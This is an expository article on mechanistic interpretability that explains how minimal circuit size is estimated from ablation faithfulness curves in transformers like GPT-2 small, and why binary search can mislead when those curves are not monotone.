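# Estimating minimal circuit size when ablation performance curves are not monotone

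## Circuits, ablation and the faithfulness curve

In mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside trained neural networks, minimal circuit size is the smallest number of a network's parts that still reproduce some behaviour after researchers disable all the others. Researchers use it to describe how concentrated a behaviour is inside a model and to compare models. They often find it by binary search, which halves the range of possible sizes at every step. Binary search is only reliable if adding parts never makes a working circuit fail, and measurements on real networks sometimes violate that condition.

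### A model as a graph of components

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, takes a text as input and gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token. The transformer computes the logits through layers containing two kinds of unit. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers have studied more than any other, has 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

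Each head and MLP adds its output to a running sum that every later unit reads. One can therefore draw the model as a graph, with the units as nodes and an edge wherever one unit's output reaches another's input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

Here, a component is any edge, attention head, neuron or learned feature that a researcher can keep or disable. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that someone proposes as sufficient for one behaviour. Hanna and colleagues count only the smallest faithful subgraph as the circuit, but the looser definition is more convenient when the size is uncertain.

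Circuit sizes in different units can't be compared directly, because keeping one attention head keeps many edges. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, counts a node as all of its outgoing edges to make sizes comparable.

### One task: indirect object identification

The natural next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild* and scored it by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small averaged a logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one, and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

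"Interpretability in the Wild: a Circuit for Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small" traced most of the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect a repeated name, such as "John", others steer attention away from it, and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. This circuit achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference.

Two of Wang and colleagues' findings make it harder to count components. A few heads write in the opposite direction to the name movers and lower the score of the correct name. Other heads do little until the name movers are disabled, then take over their function. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

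### Three ways to disable a component

Researchers test a circuit by disabling everything outside it. They cannot simply remove a head, because later units still require its output as input. Ablation replaces that output with a substitute value, and three substitutes are common.

Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value inside a network. Wang and colleagues point out that later units may rely on a component's average output as a constant, and found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

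Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs, which removes only the information that varies across the set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences that used the same templates but with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is repeated and keeps the grammar. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation but acknowledges its known weaknesses: an average can put the network into a state that no real text produces, and it can remove variation that the computation depends on.

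The third substitute comes from a corrupted input. The researcher runs the model on an altered sentence, stores the activations, and copies them into the run on the original sentence for every component outside the circuit. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to another name, such as "Sally", so that nothing in the sentence favours "John" or "Mary" as the answer, and the logit difference drops from 3.80 to 0.03. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, instead make Mary the giver, so that "John" becomes the right answer and the score changes sign. The circuit then has to reverse a preference for "John", whereas under the first corruption it has to produce a preference for "Mary" where there was almost none.

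Ablation choices strongly affect the results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the procedures of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two matched. Some ablated whole nodes, which changes what every later unit receives, while others ablated edges, which changes the input of only one receiver. When they re-scored known circuits under such variations, the scores shifted substantially, and they concluded that the ablation partly defines the task. Circuit size also depends on the ablation, so a reported size is well defined only if the ablation is specified. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein language models detect repeats, ran circuit discovery on the model ESM-3 with several kinds of corrupted input and found that the choice affected the circuit's compactness more than the underlying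 mechanism.

### The faithfulness ratio

Raw logit differences are hard to compare across tasks, so researchers rescale them. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, writes the faithfulness of a circuit of k edges as

F(k) = (Y(circuit) − Y(corrupt)) / (Y(clean) − Y(corrupt)).

The faithfulness of a circuit with k components is (Y(circuit) − Y(corrupt)) / (Y(clean) − Y(corrupt)), where Y is the task score, here the average logit difference. Y(clean) is the score of the intact model, Y(corrupt) is the score with every component ablated, and Y(circuit) is the score with only the circuit's k components left at their normal values. Faithfulness is 0 when the circuit recovers none of the score lost to ablation and 1 when it matches the full model. Hanna and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues use the same ratio with different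 notation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intact model scores 3.5 and the fully corrupted one −0.5. The gap to recover is 4.0.

| What the circuit keeps | Logit difference | F |
|---|---|---|
| A few of the name movers | 1.5 | (1.5 + 0.5) / 4.0 = 0.50 |
| Most of the mechanism | 2.9 | (2.9 + 0.5) / 4.0 = 0.85 |
| Every helpful head, none of the opposing ones | 4.3 | (4.3 + 0.5) / 4.0 = 1.20 |
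| Mostly opposing heads | −0.9 | (−0.9 + 0.5) / 4.0 = −0.10 |

The third row shows that faithfulness can exceed 1. A circuit without the opposing heads favours "Mary" more strongly than the model does, so it performs the task better but describes the model less accurately. To deal with this ambiguity, Mueller and colleagues report two summaries over all circuit sizes. The area under the faithfulness curve measures performance, and the area between the curve and 1 measures departure from the model in either direction.

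Overshoot is common. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) list areas under the curve as high as 3.20, for indirect object identification in Google's Gemma-2 model. Their horizontal axis shows circuit size from 0 to 1, so an area above 1 means that the curve exceeds 1 somewhere. Faithfulness can also be negative. Elimadi measured −1.08 for a 32-edge circuit on the same task.

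A circuit passes if its faithfulness ratio reaches a chosen threshold τ. Hanna and colleagues use 0.85, and Tigges and colleagues use 0.80. A circuit can reach τ on a set of prompts without being the right one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size from the same discovery method and reports pairs in which the more faithful circuit did worse on held-out data.

### Ranking the components

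A model with n components has 2^n possible circuits. For the edges of GPT-2 small, 2^n has 9,781 digits, so nobody tests every circuit. The usual method is to score every component for importance, sort by score, and consider only the circuits made of the top 1, the top 2, the top 3 and so on. This leaves n nested candidates.

The most direct way to score components is to ablate one edge at a time, run the model, and record how much the task score changes. This takes at least one run per edge. It also gives misleading scores to components that can substitute for one another, because ablating a backup head has little effect while the head it backs up still works. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) quantifies this problem on GPT-2 small by measuring how well each method ranks the backup heads, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. One-at-a-time ablation scored between 0.60 and 0.75,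 depending on the ablation value. Scoring heads after ablating the primary ones raised this to between 0.94 and 0.97.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that also removes edges one at a time but makes each removal permanent. It works backwards from the output to the input. At each edge, it substitutes the corrupted activation and measures how much further the output probabilities move from those of the full model. If the increase is below a preset cutoff, ACDC removes the edge and runs the next test on the reduced graph. On a task about completing year ranges, it kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges. Each cutoff yields one circuit, so finding circuits of different sizes requires several cutoffs, and the smaller circuits need not be contained in the larger ones. ACDC also takes a lot of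 compute on large models, because the number of steps grows with the number of edges, and the 13-billion-parameter model CodeLlama has 3.88 million edges.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of ablating each edge without a separate run for each one. It multiplies the change in the edge's activation between the clean and corrupted inputs by the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss responds to a small change at the edge's receiving end. The product is a linear estimate of the ablation's effect, and computing it for every edge takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate can be poor. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found only a weak match with the true ablation effects on one task (R² = 0.27), although EAP still recovered known circuits better overall than ACDC did.

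A straight-line estimate fails worst where the loss is flat at the clean input, because the gradient there is close to zero however much the edge matters. To address this, Hanna and colleagues designed EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs. Five steps were enough in their tests. On subject–verb agreement, plain EAP produced completely unfaithful circuits at every size below 1,000 edges, in part because it underestimated a crucial edge from the input to the first MLP. EAP-IG avoided this failure. On indirect object identification, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from true ablation effects quickly passed 0.8.

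Learned masks treat finding a circuit as an optimisation problem. Edge Pruning, introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024), gives every edge an adjustable number between 0 and 1 that blends its clean activation (at 1) with its corrupted one (at 0). Training adjusts all the numbers together to keep the output close to the full model's while pushing as many of them as possible to 0, and a final cutoff then determines which edges to keep. Because the numbers are trained together, the method can account for interactions between edges that scoring each edge separately misses. On a varied version of the John-and-Mary task, the next-best method needed 2.65 times as many edges to reach the same faithfulness.

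In the comparison by Mueller and colleagues, EAP-IG with corrupted-input ablation did best on average, and a mask method was competitive. Scoring edges by their exact one-at-a-time effects did not always do best. They attribute this partly to using fewer examples and partly to scoring each edge in isolation.

Some smaller decisions also affect the order. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by the absolute value of their scores, so that edges which lower the task score stay in the circuit, treating them as a real part of the behaviour. They also build the circuit backwards from the output, each time adding the highest-scoring edge that connects to it, because simply taking the top k edges can include some that have no path to the output.

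### The curve and its smallest passing size

When the ranking is fixed, F depends only on k, and this function is called the faithfulness curve. Elimadi measured it on indirect object identification for a GPT-2 small model with some further training. F was 0.13 at 128 edges, 0.73 at 512, 0.87 at 1,000, 0.90 at 4,000, 0.98 at 16,000, and 1 for the whole graph. A second copy, which Elimadi trained to resist adversarial perturbations, reached 0.97 at 2,000 edges, fell to 0.92 at 4,000, and rose to 0.98 at 8,000. A curve can fall like this when the added edges push the output away from the answer.

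The full model is perfectly faithful to itself, so a circuit must also leave out most of the model to be worth studying. Researchers therefore look for the smallest k at which F(k) reaches τ. Hanna and colleagues aimed for 1–2% of the edges at 85% faithfulness. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same 85% criterion to four models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Researchers also base further claims on the resulting circuit sizes. Tigges and colleagues report that circuit size grows with model size, and Elimadi reports that adversarial training cuts the edges needed for 90% faithfulness from 4,000 to 1,000.

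Checking every circuit size k on GPT-2 small would take 32,491 evaluations, while binary search takes about fifteen. Tigges and colleagues, who had to find circuits at many stages of training, used binary search between 1 edge and 5% of the model's edges. Binary search tests a size in the middle of the remaining range and, if that circuit fails, discards every smaller size untested. This is justified only if the curve is monotone, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. Otherwise, the search may discard a smaller circuit that passes.

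## Deciding which size is to be estimated

"Minimal circuit size" can refer to at least three quantities, and whether a binary search has returned the wrong number depends on which one the researcher wanted. The quantities are sometimes equal, but they can differ several-fold when the faithfulness curve dips back below the threshold.

### Three sizes and their order

For a fixed ranking of n components, ablation, set of prompts and threshold τ, the first crossing is the smallest k at which F(k) reaches τ. The stable crossing is the smallest k such that F is at or above τ at k and at every larger size. The smallest passing circuit is the passing circuit with the fewest components among all 2^n subsets, regardless of the ranking. All three exist because the full model always passes.

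Their sizes always satisfy

smallest passing circuit ≤ first crossing ≤ stable crossing.

The smallest passing circuit is no larger than the circuit at the first crossing, because that circuit passes. The first crossing is no larger than the stable crossing, because the circuit at the stable crossing also passes and the first crossing is by definition the smallest passing size on the ranking.

If the pass/fail test is monotone, the two crossings are equal. Every larger circuit on the ranking contains the first-crossing circuit, so it also passes, and F stays at or above τ from the first crossing onwards. The converse holds along the ranking: if the crossings are equal, no smaller size passes and no larger size fails. F need not be monotone, provided it does not fall below τ after first reaching it. Even on a monotone curve, the smallest passing circuit can be smaller than both crossings,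 because a ranking gives only one candidate circuit at each size.

Take an invented model with 1,024 ranked components and τ = 0.85, and suppose that its circuits pass and fail as follows.

| Size k | Result | Number of sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 119 | fails | 119 |
| 120 to 300 | passes | 181 |
| 301 to 700 | fails | 400 |
| 701 to 1,024 | passes | 324 |

The first crossing is 120 and the stable crossing is 701, which is 5.8 times as large. A curve like this could arise if the components ranked just after 300 push the output towards the wrong answer and the components that counteract them rank even lower. The curve shows only that the smallest passing circuit has 120 components or fewer. If the ranking is by absolute score, as in Hanna and colleagues' method, and 20 of the top 120 components lower the task score, the other 100 might pass without them.

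The gap between the crossings also depends on τ. The dip to 0.92 that Elimadi measured in the adversarially trained GPT-2 small does not affect the gap when τ is 0.90. When τ is 0.95, the circuit passes at 2,000 edges, fails at 4,000 and passes again at 8,000, so the first crossing is at most 2,000 edges and the stable crossing is above 4,000.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) uses the idea behind the stable crossing under another name. It measures unfaithfulness, U = |1 − F|, and defines the pessimistic unfaithfulness of a circuit size as the highest U over all larger sizes. Choosing the smallest size whose pessimistic unfaithfulness is within some tolerance amounts to choosing a stable crossing, except that U also penalises overshoot. With a tolerance of 0.15, F must stay between 0.85 and 1.15, so a curve that overshoots can meet a one-sided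 threshold long before it meets this one. Wu and colleagues tested only some sizes and took the highest U they saw, so they could have missed a dip in F between two tested sizes. The same is true of any stable crossing estimated from a grid.

Wu and colleagues were motivated by a prompt on subject–verb agreement for which U was 0.267 with just 31 edges, then rose to around 80 as the circuit grew. F was therefore about 0.73 or 1.27 at 31 edges, and later about −79 or 81. They found that values this extreme usually occur when the intact model's response to the change of input is close to zero, because that response is the denominator of the ratio. They also argue that a small circuit can match the model's output on a single input by coincidence while computing a different function. Adding components can then bring the circuit closer to the model overall but further from it on that input. Population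 curves, which cover many prompts, were closer to monotone. A first crossing based on one or a few prompts is therefore weak evidence that the circuit contains the mechanism.

### Four notions of minimality

Other definitions ignore the ranking and concern the effect of removing components from a circuit that passes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four, from weakest to strongest:

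- A passing circuit is quasi-minimal if it contains at least one component whose removal makes it fail.
- It is locally minimal if removing any single component makes it fail.
- It is subset-minimal if removing any set of components, of whatever size, makes it fail.
- It is cardinally minimal if no passing circuit in the model has fewer components.

If the empty circuit fails, each notion implies the ones above it in the list. A cardinally minimal circuit is the same as a smallest passing circuit, the term used on the previous pages.

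Hadad and colleagues illustrate the differences on a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network has six nodes and combines their outputs by XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Node v₁ outputs x₂, v₂ and v₃ output x₁, v₄ and v₅ output x₁ ⊕ x₂, and v₆ outputs x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0. Two equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the whole network outputs x₂. A circuit passes if it outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs when every removed node contributes 0.

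Of the 64 subsets of nodes, 16 pass. A subset passes if it includes v₁ and, from each of the two duplicate pairs, either both nodes or neither, which gives four circuits. It also passes if it leaves out v₁ and includes exactly one node from each pair, which gives another four. Adding v₆ to any of these eight doesn't change the result, so the total is 16. Checking each of them against the definitions gives the following counts.

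| Notion | Example | Circuits that qualify | Their sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆} | 16 | 1 to 6 |
| Locally minimal | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | 8 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Subset-minimal | {v₂, v₄} | 5 | 1, 2 |
| Cardinally minimal | {v₁} | 1 | 1 |

Hadad and colleagues use {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but removing any of its nodes breaks it, so it is also locally minimal. The full network shows the difference more clearly. It is quasi-minimal because removing v₁ breaks it, but it is not locally minimal because it still works without v₆. One person could report that the "minimal circuit" of this six-node network has one node and another that it has six, and both would be correct under a published definition.

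The network also has a faithfulness curve that goes up and down. Adding the nodes in the order v₁ to v₆ gives:

| k | Node added | Output of the circuit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v₁ | x₂ | passes |
| 2 | v₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | fails |
| 3 | v₃ | x₂ | passes |
| 4 | v₄ | x₁ | fails |
| 5 | v₅ | x₂ | passes |
| 6 | v₆ | x₂ | passes |

The first crossing is 1 and the stable crossing is 5. Moving v₁ to the end gives the order v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆, v₁. The circuit then fails at every size up to five and passes at six. This curve is monotone and both crossings equal 6, although v₁ alone would pass. A monotone curve is therefore not evidence that the ranking is good.

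Quasi-minimality is too weak to distinguish the two crossings. At each crossing, the top k components pass and the top k − 1 fail, so removing component k breaks the circuit. In the 1,024-component example, the circuits of size 120 and 701 are both quasi-minimal. A binary search guarantees only that the circuit it finds is quasi-minimal, so we can't tell from the guarantee which of the two it has found.

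Finding a locally minimal circuit requires more work. One method is to try removing each remaining component in turn, keep every removal that leaves the circuit passing, and repeat until a full round removes nothing. In the worst case, each round removes only one component, so a circuit of 1,024 components takes 1,024 + 1,023 + … + 1 = 524,800 tests. The result can still contain a much smaller passing circuit, because the effects of two components sometimes cancel, and the circuit may then pass with both removed but fail with only one removed.

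Niels and Iván, two participants in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, give an example in their critique of the criteria Wang and colleagues used for the indirect object circuit. Node A performs the task alone, a second node always outputs −1, a third always outputs +1, and the network adds the three outputs. Removing either constant node makes the sum wrong, so all three nodes look necessary when tested one at a time, even though A is sufficient. If a researcher merges the two constant nodes, the merged node can be removed without changing the sum, and the circuit is no longer minimal. A claim of local minimality therefore holds only for the chosen unit, so a circuit that is locally minimal in edges can still contain superfluous heads.

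Monotonicity removes this particular trap, provided it holds for every pair of nested circuits and not just along one ranking. Suppose a locally minimal circuit contained a smaller passing circuit. Adding back all but one of the missing components would, by monotonicity, leave a circuit that still passes. But this circuit is the original minus one component, which local minimality says must fail. Locally minimal and subset-minimal circuits are therefore the same thing under a monotone test, and Hadad and colleagues prove that a single round of one-at-a-time removal then finds one. (They also construct tests that are monotone by design.)

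Even when the test is monotone, removing components one at a time may not find the smallest circuit. For example, a circuit might pass a monotone test if it contains either component a or both b and c. A round of removals that starts with a will drop it, since b and c suffice, and then has to keep both b and c, even though a alone would have passed.

### How hard the smallest passing circuit is to find

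Most readers probably take "minimal circuit" to mean the smallest passing circuit. Its size is also the hardest of the candidates to compute. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyzed how the computation needed to find various kinds of circuit grows with the size of the network. They call these problems queries and consider a local version of each, in which the circuit has to match the model on given inputs, and a global version, in which it has to match on every possible input.

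| Query | Local version | Global version |
|---|---|---|
| Passing circuit with at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Smallest passing circuit | hard to approximate | hard to approximate |
| Subset-minimal circuit with at most u neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Subset-minimal circuit of any size | open | open |
| Quasi-minimal circuit of any size | polynomial time | open |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, the usual standard for a tractable problem. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems whose solutions are easy to check. For a local query, one can check a proposed circuit by running it on the given inputs. The global query belongs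 to Σ₂ᵖ, a class that complexity theorists believe is harder still. For this query, even checking a proposed circuit is difficult, because one has to rule out a mismatch on every possible input.

Approximating the minimum circuit size is also hard. Adolfi and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, and none can get arbitrarily close to it in ratio. They also exclude three kinds of probabilistic algorithm: those that are fast and correct on nearly all instances, those that are fast and correct with high probability, and those that are always correct and usually fast. The ratio result alone does not exclude an algorithm that always stays within, for example, ten times the minimum, but such a guarantee would be of little use for comparing two models whose circuits differ threefold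 in size.

Finding a passing circuit of bounded size can be hard even when the network is not unusually deep and the circuit is not unusually large. Adolfi and colleagues studied this with parameterised complexity, which asks whether the non-polynomial part of a problem's running time can depend only on some quantity that is small in practice. Under standard assumptions, the running time for this problem cannot be confined in this way to the network's depth, its number of input or output neurons, its largest weight or bias, or the size of the circuit. In the 1,024-component example, more than 10^158 subsets have fewer than 120 components, and exhaustive search would have to check them all to show that 120 is the minimum.

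These theorems concern multi-layer perceptrons in which every neuron is a separate component, and a circuit passes only if its output equals the model's exactly. For the queries in the table, neurons outside the circuit are set to zero. Adolfi and colleagues also analysed patching, where those neurons instead take their activations from other inputs, much as in corrupted-input ablation. They found the same pattern. Finding a small patched circuit is NP-complete in the local version and NP-hard in the global one, finding the smallest is hard to approximate, and finding a quasi-minimal one on given inputs takes polynomial time.

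Most published circuit sizes come from a different setting, where the components are a transformer's edges or attention heads and a circuit passes if its average faithfulness reaches 0.80 or 0.85. The results of Adolfi and colleagues are still relevant to searches among a transformer's neurons, because transformers contain multi-layer perceptrons. The results do not cover cases where approximate agreement is enough, which Adolfi and colleagues list as future work. They are also worst-case results, so a particular trained network might have a structure that makes its smallest circuit easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. They see more promise in translating local queries into the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete but has good practical solvers.

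Their analysis offers an explanation for why existing methods seem to work anyway. ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm for removing edges one at a time, runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard queries in general. But it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which reproduce the behaviour and contain a breaking point, though they may include many superfluous parts. The circuit sizes reported in the field usually seem to be sizes of quasi-minimal circuits. They are upper bounds on the size of the smallest passing circuit, and a researcher who wants to claim more needs a separate argument for a lower bound.

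### Matching the quantity to the purpose

If the aim is the shortest description of a behaviour, the quantity to estimate is the size of the smallest passing circuit, which is best reported as an upper bound. In the 1,024-component example, a single passing circuit with 120 components proves a bound of "at most 120 components", regardless of the curve above 120, including the dip between 301 and 700. Later pruning can only lower the bound.

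However, the shortest description will often be incomplete. Niels and Iván describe a network in which node A does half of a task, B₁ does the other half, and B₂ takes over whenever a researcher ablates B₁. The circuit {A, B₁} passes with two nodes, but it leaves out B₂ and so doesn't show that the full model would survive the loss of B₁, as GPT-2 small largely survives the loss of its name movers. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour or predict what happens after damage needs to know about B₂, and should not treat the smallest passing circuit as the whole mechanism.

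The stable crossing is the better choice when other people will build on the circuit and may enlarge it. Suppose a researcher finds the first crossing at 120 and adds the next 200 components as a safety margin. The resulting 320-component circuit fails. If the researcher starts from 701 instead, the circuit still passes after any additions that follow the ranking. A circuit made of the top 701 components plus the one ranked 900th is not on the curve, so it may fail even though 701 is the stable crossing. Arbitrary additions would be safe only if every larger circuit containing the chosen one passed, which is a much stronger condition.

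*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* compares models trained with most of their weights at zero to dense models of similar pretraining loss. After pruning, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller, averaged over the tasks. Such a ratio can be informative even if neither size is the true minimum, because errors that inflate both sizes by the same factor cancel. They do not cancel if the ranking or pruning method works better on one of the models. This effect can be large, since the XOR network's first crossing is 1 or 6 depending only on where v₁ comes in the order. A comparison should therefore use the same ranking method, ablation, unit and τ for both models, and its result should be read as describing the models under that method.

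A comparison of two models also has to use the same crossing for both, and the choice of crossing can change which model's behaviour appears more concentrated. Suppose a second model, also with 1,024 components, has a monotone curve that reaches 0.85 at k = 400. The first model's behaviour is more concentrated when first crossings are compared (120 against 400), but less concentrated when stable crossings are compared (701 against 400). Neither result is a measurement error, because the first crossing measures how few top-ranked components can reproduce the behaviour, while the stable crossing measures how many are needed before further additions stop mattering. A paper with no strong reason to prefer one measure should report both, even though this means measuring the curve well beyond the first crossing.

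## Checking whether the curve is monotone

Binary search is safe even on a curve that falls many times, as long as the curve never drops back below τ after reaching it. Someone checking a curve therefore has to find out whether it falls, whether any fall takes a passing circuit below τ, and what caused the fall, because the cause determines which remedy will work.

### Components that lower the score

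The simplest cause of a non-monotone curve is a component that works against the task, such as the negative name movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Researchers also describe copy-suppression heads, which lower a token's logit when the token has appeared in the text and earlier layers already favour it. Such a head has little effect in a circuit that does not yet favour the correct answer, "Mary", and lowers performance most once the circuit includes the name movers.

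Whether a harmful component causes a dip depends on the order in which components are added. Suppose five components change F by +0.6, +0.4, −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1, whatever else the circuit contains. The effects sum to 1, the faithfulness of the full model. The table shows them added in order of absolute score and in order of signed score. The signed order puts the −0.3 component last.

| Size | F, absolute order | F ≥ 0.85? | F, signed order | F ≥ 0.85? | F within 0.15 of 1? |
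|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | fails | 0.6 | fails | fails |
| 2 | 1.0 | passes | 1.0 | passes | passes |
| 3 | 0.7 | fails | 1.2 | passes | fails |
| 4 | 0.9 | passes | 1.3 | passes | fails |
| 5 | 1.0 | passes | 1.0 | passes | passes |

Absolute order produces a dip at size 3, but signed order does not. Signed order avoids such dips for any number of components whose effects add. F rises while the effects are positive, then falls to 1 while they are negative, so once it reaches a threshold of 1 or less, it never drops back below it.

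Hanna and colleagues accept that signed order would give better-performing circuits, but use absolute order to keep the harmful components in.

The last column of the table, also for the signed order, shows the results for a two-sided target, where a circuit also fails if F is too far above 1. Sizes 3 and 4 now fail because they overshoot, while a smaller and a larger size pass. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) uses a two-sided score of this kind, 1 − min(|1 − F|, 1), which gives 0.68 both for F = 1.32 and for F = 0.68. The score suits a researcher who wants a circuit to match the model and not just perform the task, but it makes binary search over the signed order riskier.

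### Effects that depend on the rest of the circuit

Two components can have large effects that cancel in the full model, like the constant nodes +1 and −1 in Niels and Iván's example. If the scores are exact and components are ordered by absolute value, the two rank next to each other, so only one circuit size includes just one of them. A long dip must have another cause, such as a wrong score for one of the pair or compensation spread across many small components. Ordering by signed score moves the pair as far apart as possible, but F is then too high at the sizes between them, which only a two-sided target penalises.

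Ranking components by signed score does not ensure a monotone curve when a component's effect can change sign depending on which others are present. In Hadad and colleagues' XOR network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the full network, so one-at-a-time ablation gives all five the same high score. Yet adding v₂ to the circuit {v₁} breaks it, and adding v₃ then repairs it. Each score measures a node's effect when all the others are present, but a circuit built from the top of the ranking lacks every lower-ranked node.

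Wu and Barez make the same point about transformers, where the effect of corrupting two edges together is not the sum of their separate effects. Backup heads are a familiar example. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) gives indirect evidence that this matters. It replaces the usual greedy selection of edges with integer linear programming, which finds the connected set of k edges with the highest total score. In early experiments, the totals rose significantly but faithfulness barely improved. The paper attributes this to the gap between the edges' estimated scores and their true importance. But even perfect single-edge scores would leave out interactions, so better estimates might not close that gap.

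The scores also vary with the prompts. Nikankin and colleagues computed EAP-IG scores on 10 samples of data and found that 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on indirect object identification had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. For Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, the figure was 6.5%. The score of an edge with almost no effect changes sign easily, and the change barely moves the edge in either order. The percentages would be more worrying if many of the edges that changed sign had large scores, but they don't distinguish large scores from small ones.

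### Activations unlike any seen in training

Ablation can make a curve erratic. Hanna and colleagues cite earlier advice to avoid zero ablation because zero may lie outside a component's normal range, so ablating even unimportant components can break the model. F then partly measures how badly ablation disrupts the network, and adding a useful component can make the disruption worse.

Corrupted-input ablation avoids one version of this problem. If all of a component's inputs still carry corrupted values, the component computes exactly its corrupted output, so adding it to the circuit changes nothing. Under zero ablation, the same component receives zeros and may output something it never produces on real text. But most components in a partial circuit receive a mixture of clean and corrupted values, and there may be no text that would produce that mixture.

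### What the benchmark areas reveal

MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, is a good place to look for falling curves because it measures F at many sizes for many methods. Its circuit track covers indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. For each method, MIB evaluates circuits with at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the edges and joins the results with straight lines. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line F = 1.

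A CPR above 1 implies that the curve falls somewhere, because a curve that exceeds 1 has to return to 1 at the full model. Arad and colleagues report CPR for EAP-IG on eleven model-task combinations in the 2025 shared task built on MIB, and nine of the values are above 1. For indirect object identification in Gemma-2, CPR is 3.20, so F peaked above 3.20 and then fell by more than 2.20.

These falls do not necessarily affect a one-sided test, since F can fall from 3.20 to 1 without going near 0.85. They also depend on how the edges are ranked. Nikankin and colleagues point out that MIB ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. For GPT-2 on indirect object identification, EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. The signed curve rises well above 1, while the absolute curve stays close to 1 over most of its length.

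Neither area depends much on F at the small sizes that circuit researchers care about. Both areas weight sizes by their share of the horizontal axis, and half of that axis lies between 50% and 100% of the edges. The measurement at 1% has a weight of 0.0075, so if F at that size dropped by 0.5, either area would change by less than 0.004. Mueller and colleagues designed the areas to compare methods without choosing a threshold, and the areas work for that purpose, but a curve with a low CMD can still have a deep dip among small circuits.

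### Measured falls

Direct measurements at known sizes are more informative. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested circuits with 5% of the edges (about 1,625 in GPT-2 small) on several versions of each task, using 200 held-out prompts per version. The table gives F on three versions of indirect object identification, with edges ranked by EAP, EAP-IG and by ablating each edge separately.

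| Prompts | EAP | EAP-IG | Separate ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Passive sentences | −0.52 | 0.52 | 1.02 |
| Three names | −0.85 | 0.56 | 1.06 |

The empty circuit has F = 0 by definition, so a value of −0.85 means that the EAP curve fell by at least 0.85 before it recovered to 1. The other two rankings showed no comparable drop at this size on the same model and task, so the drop comes from EAP's ranking and is not a general property of GPT-2 small.

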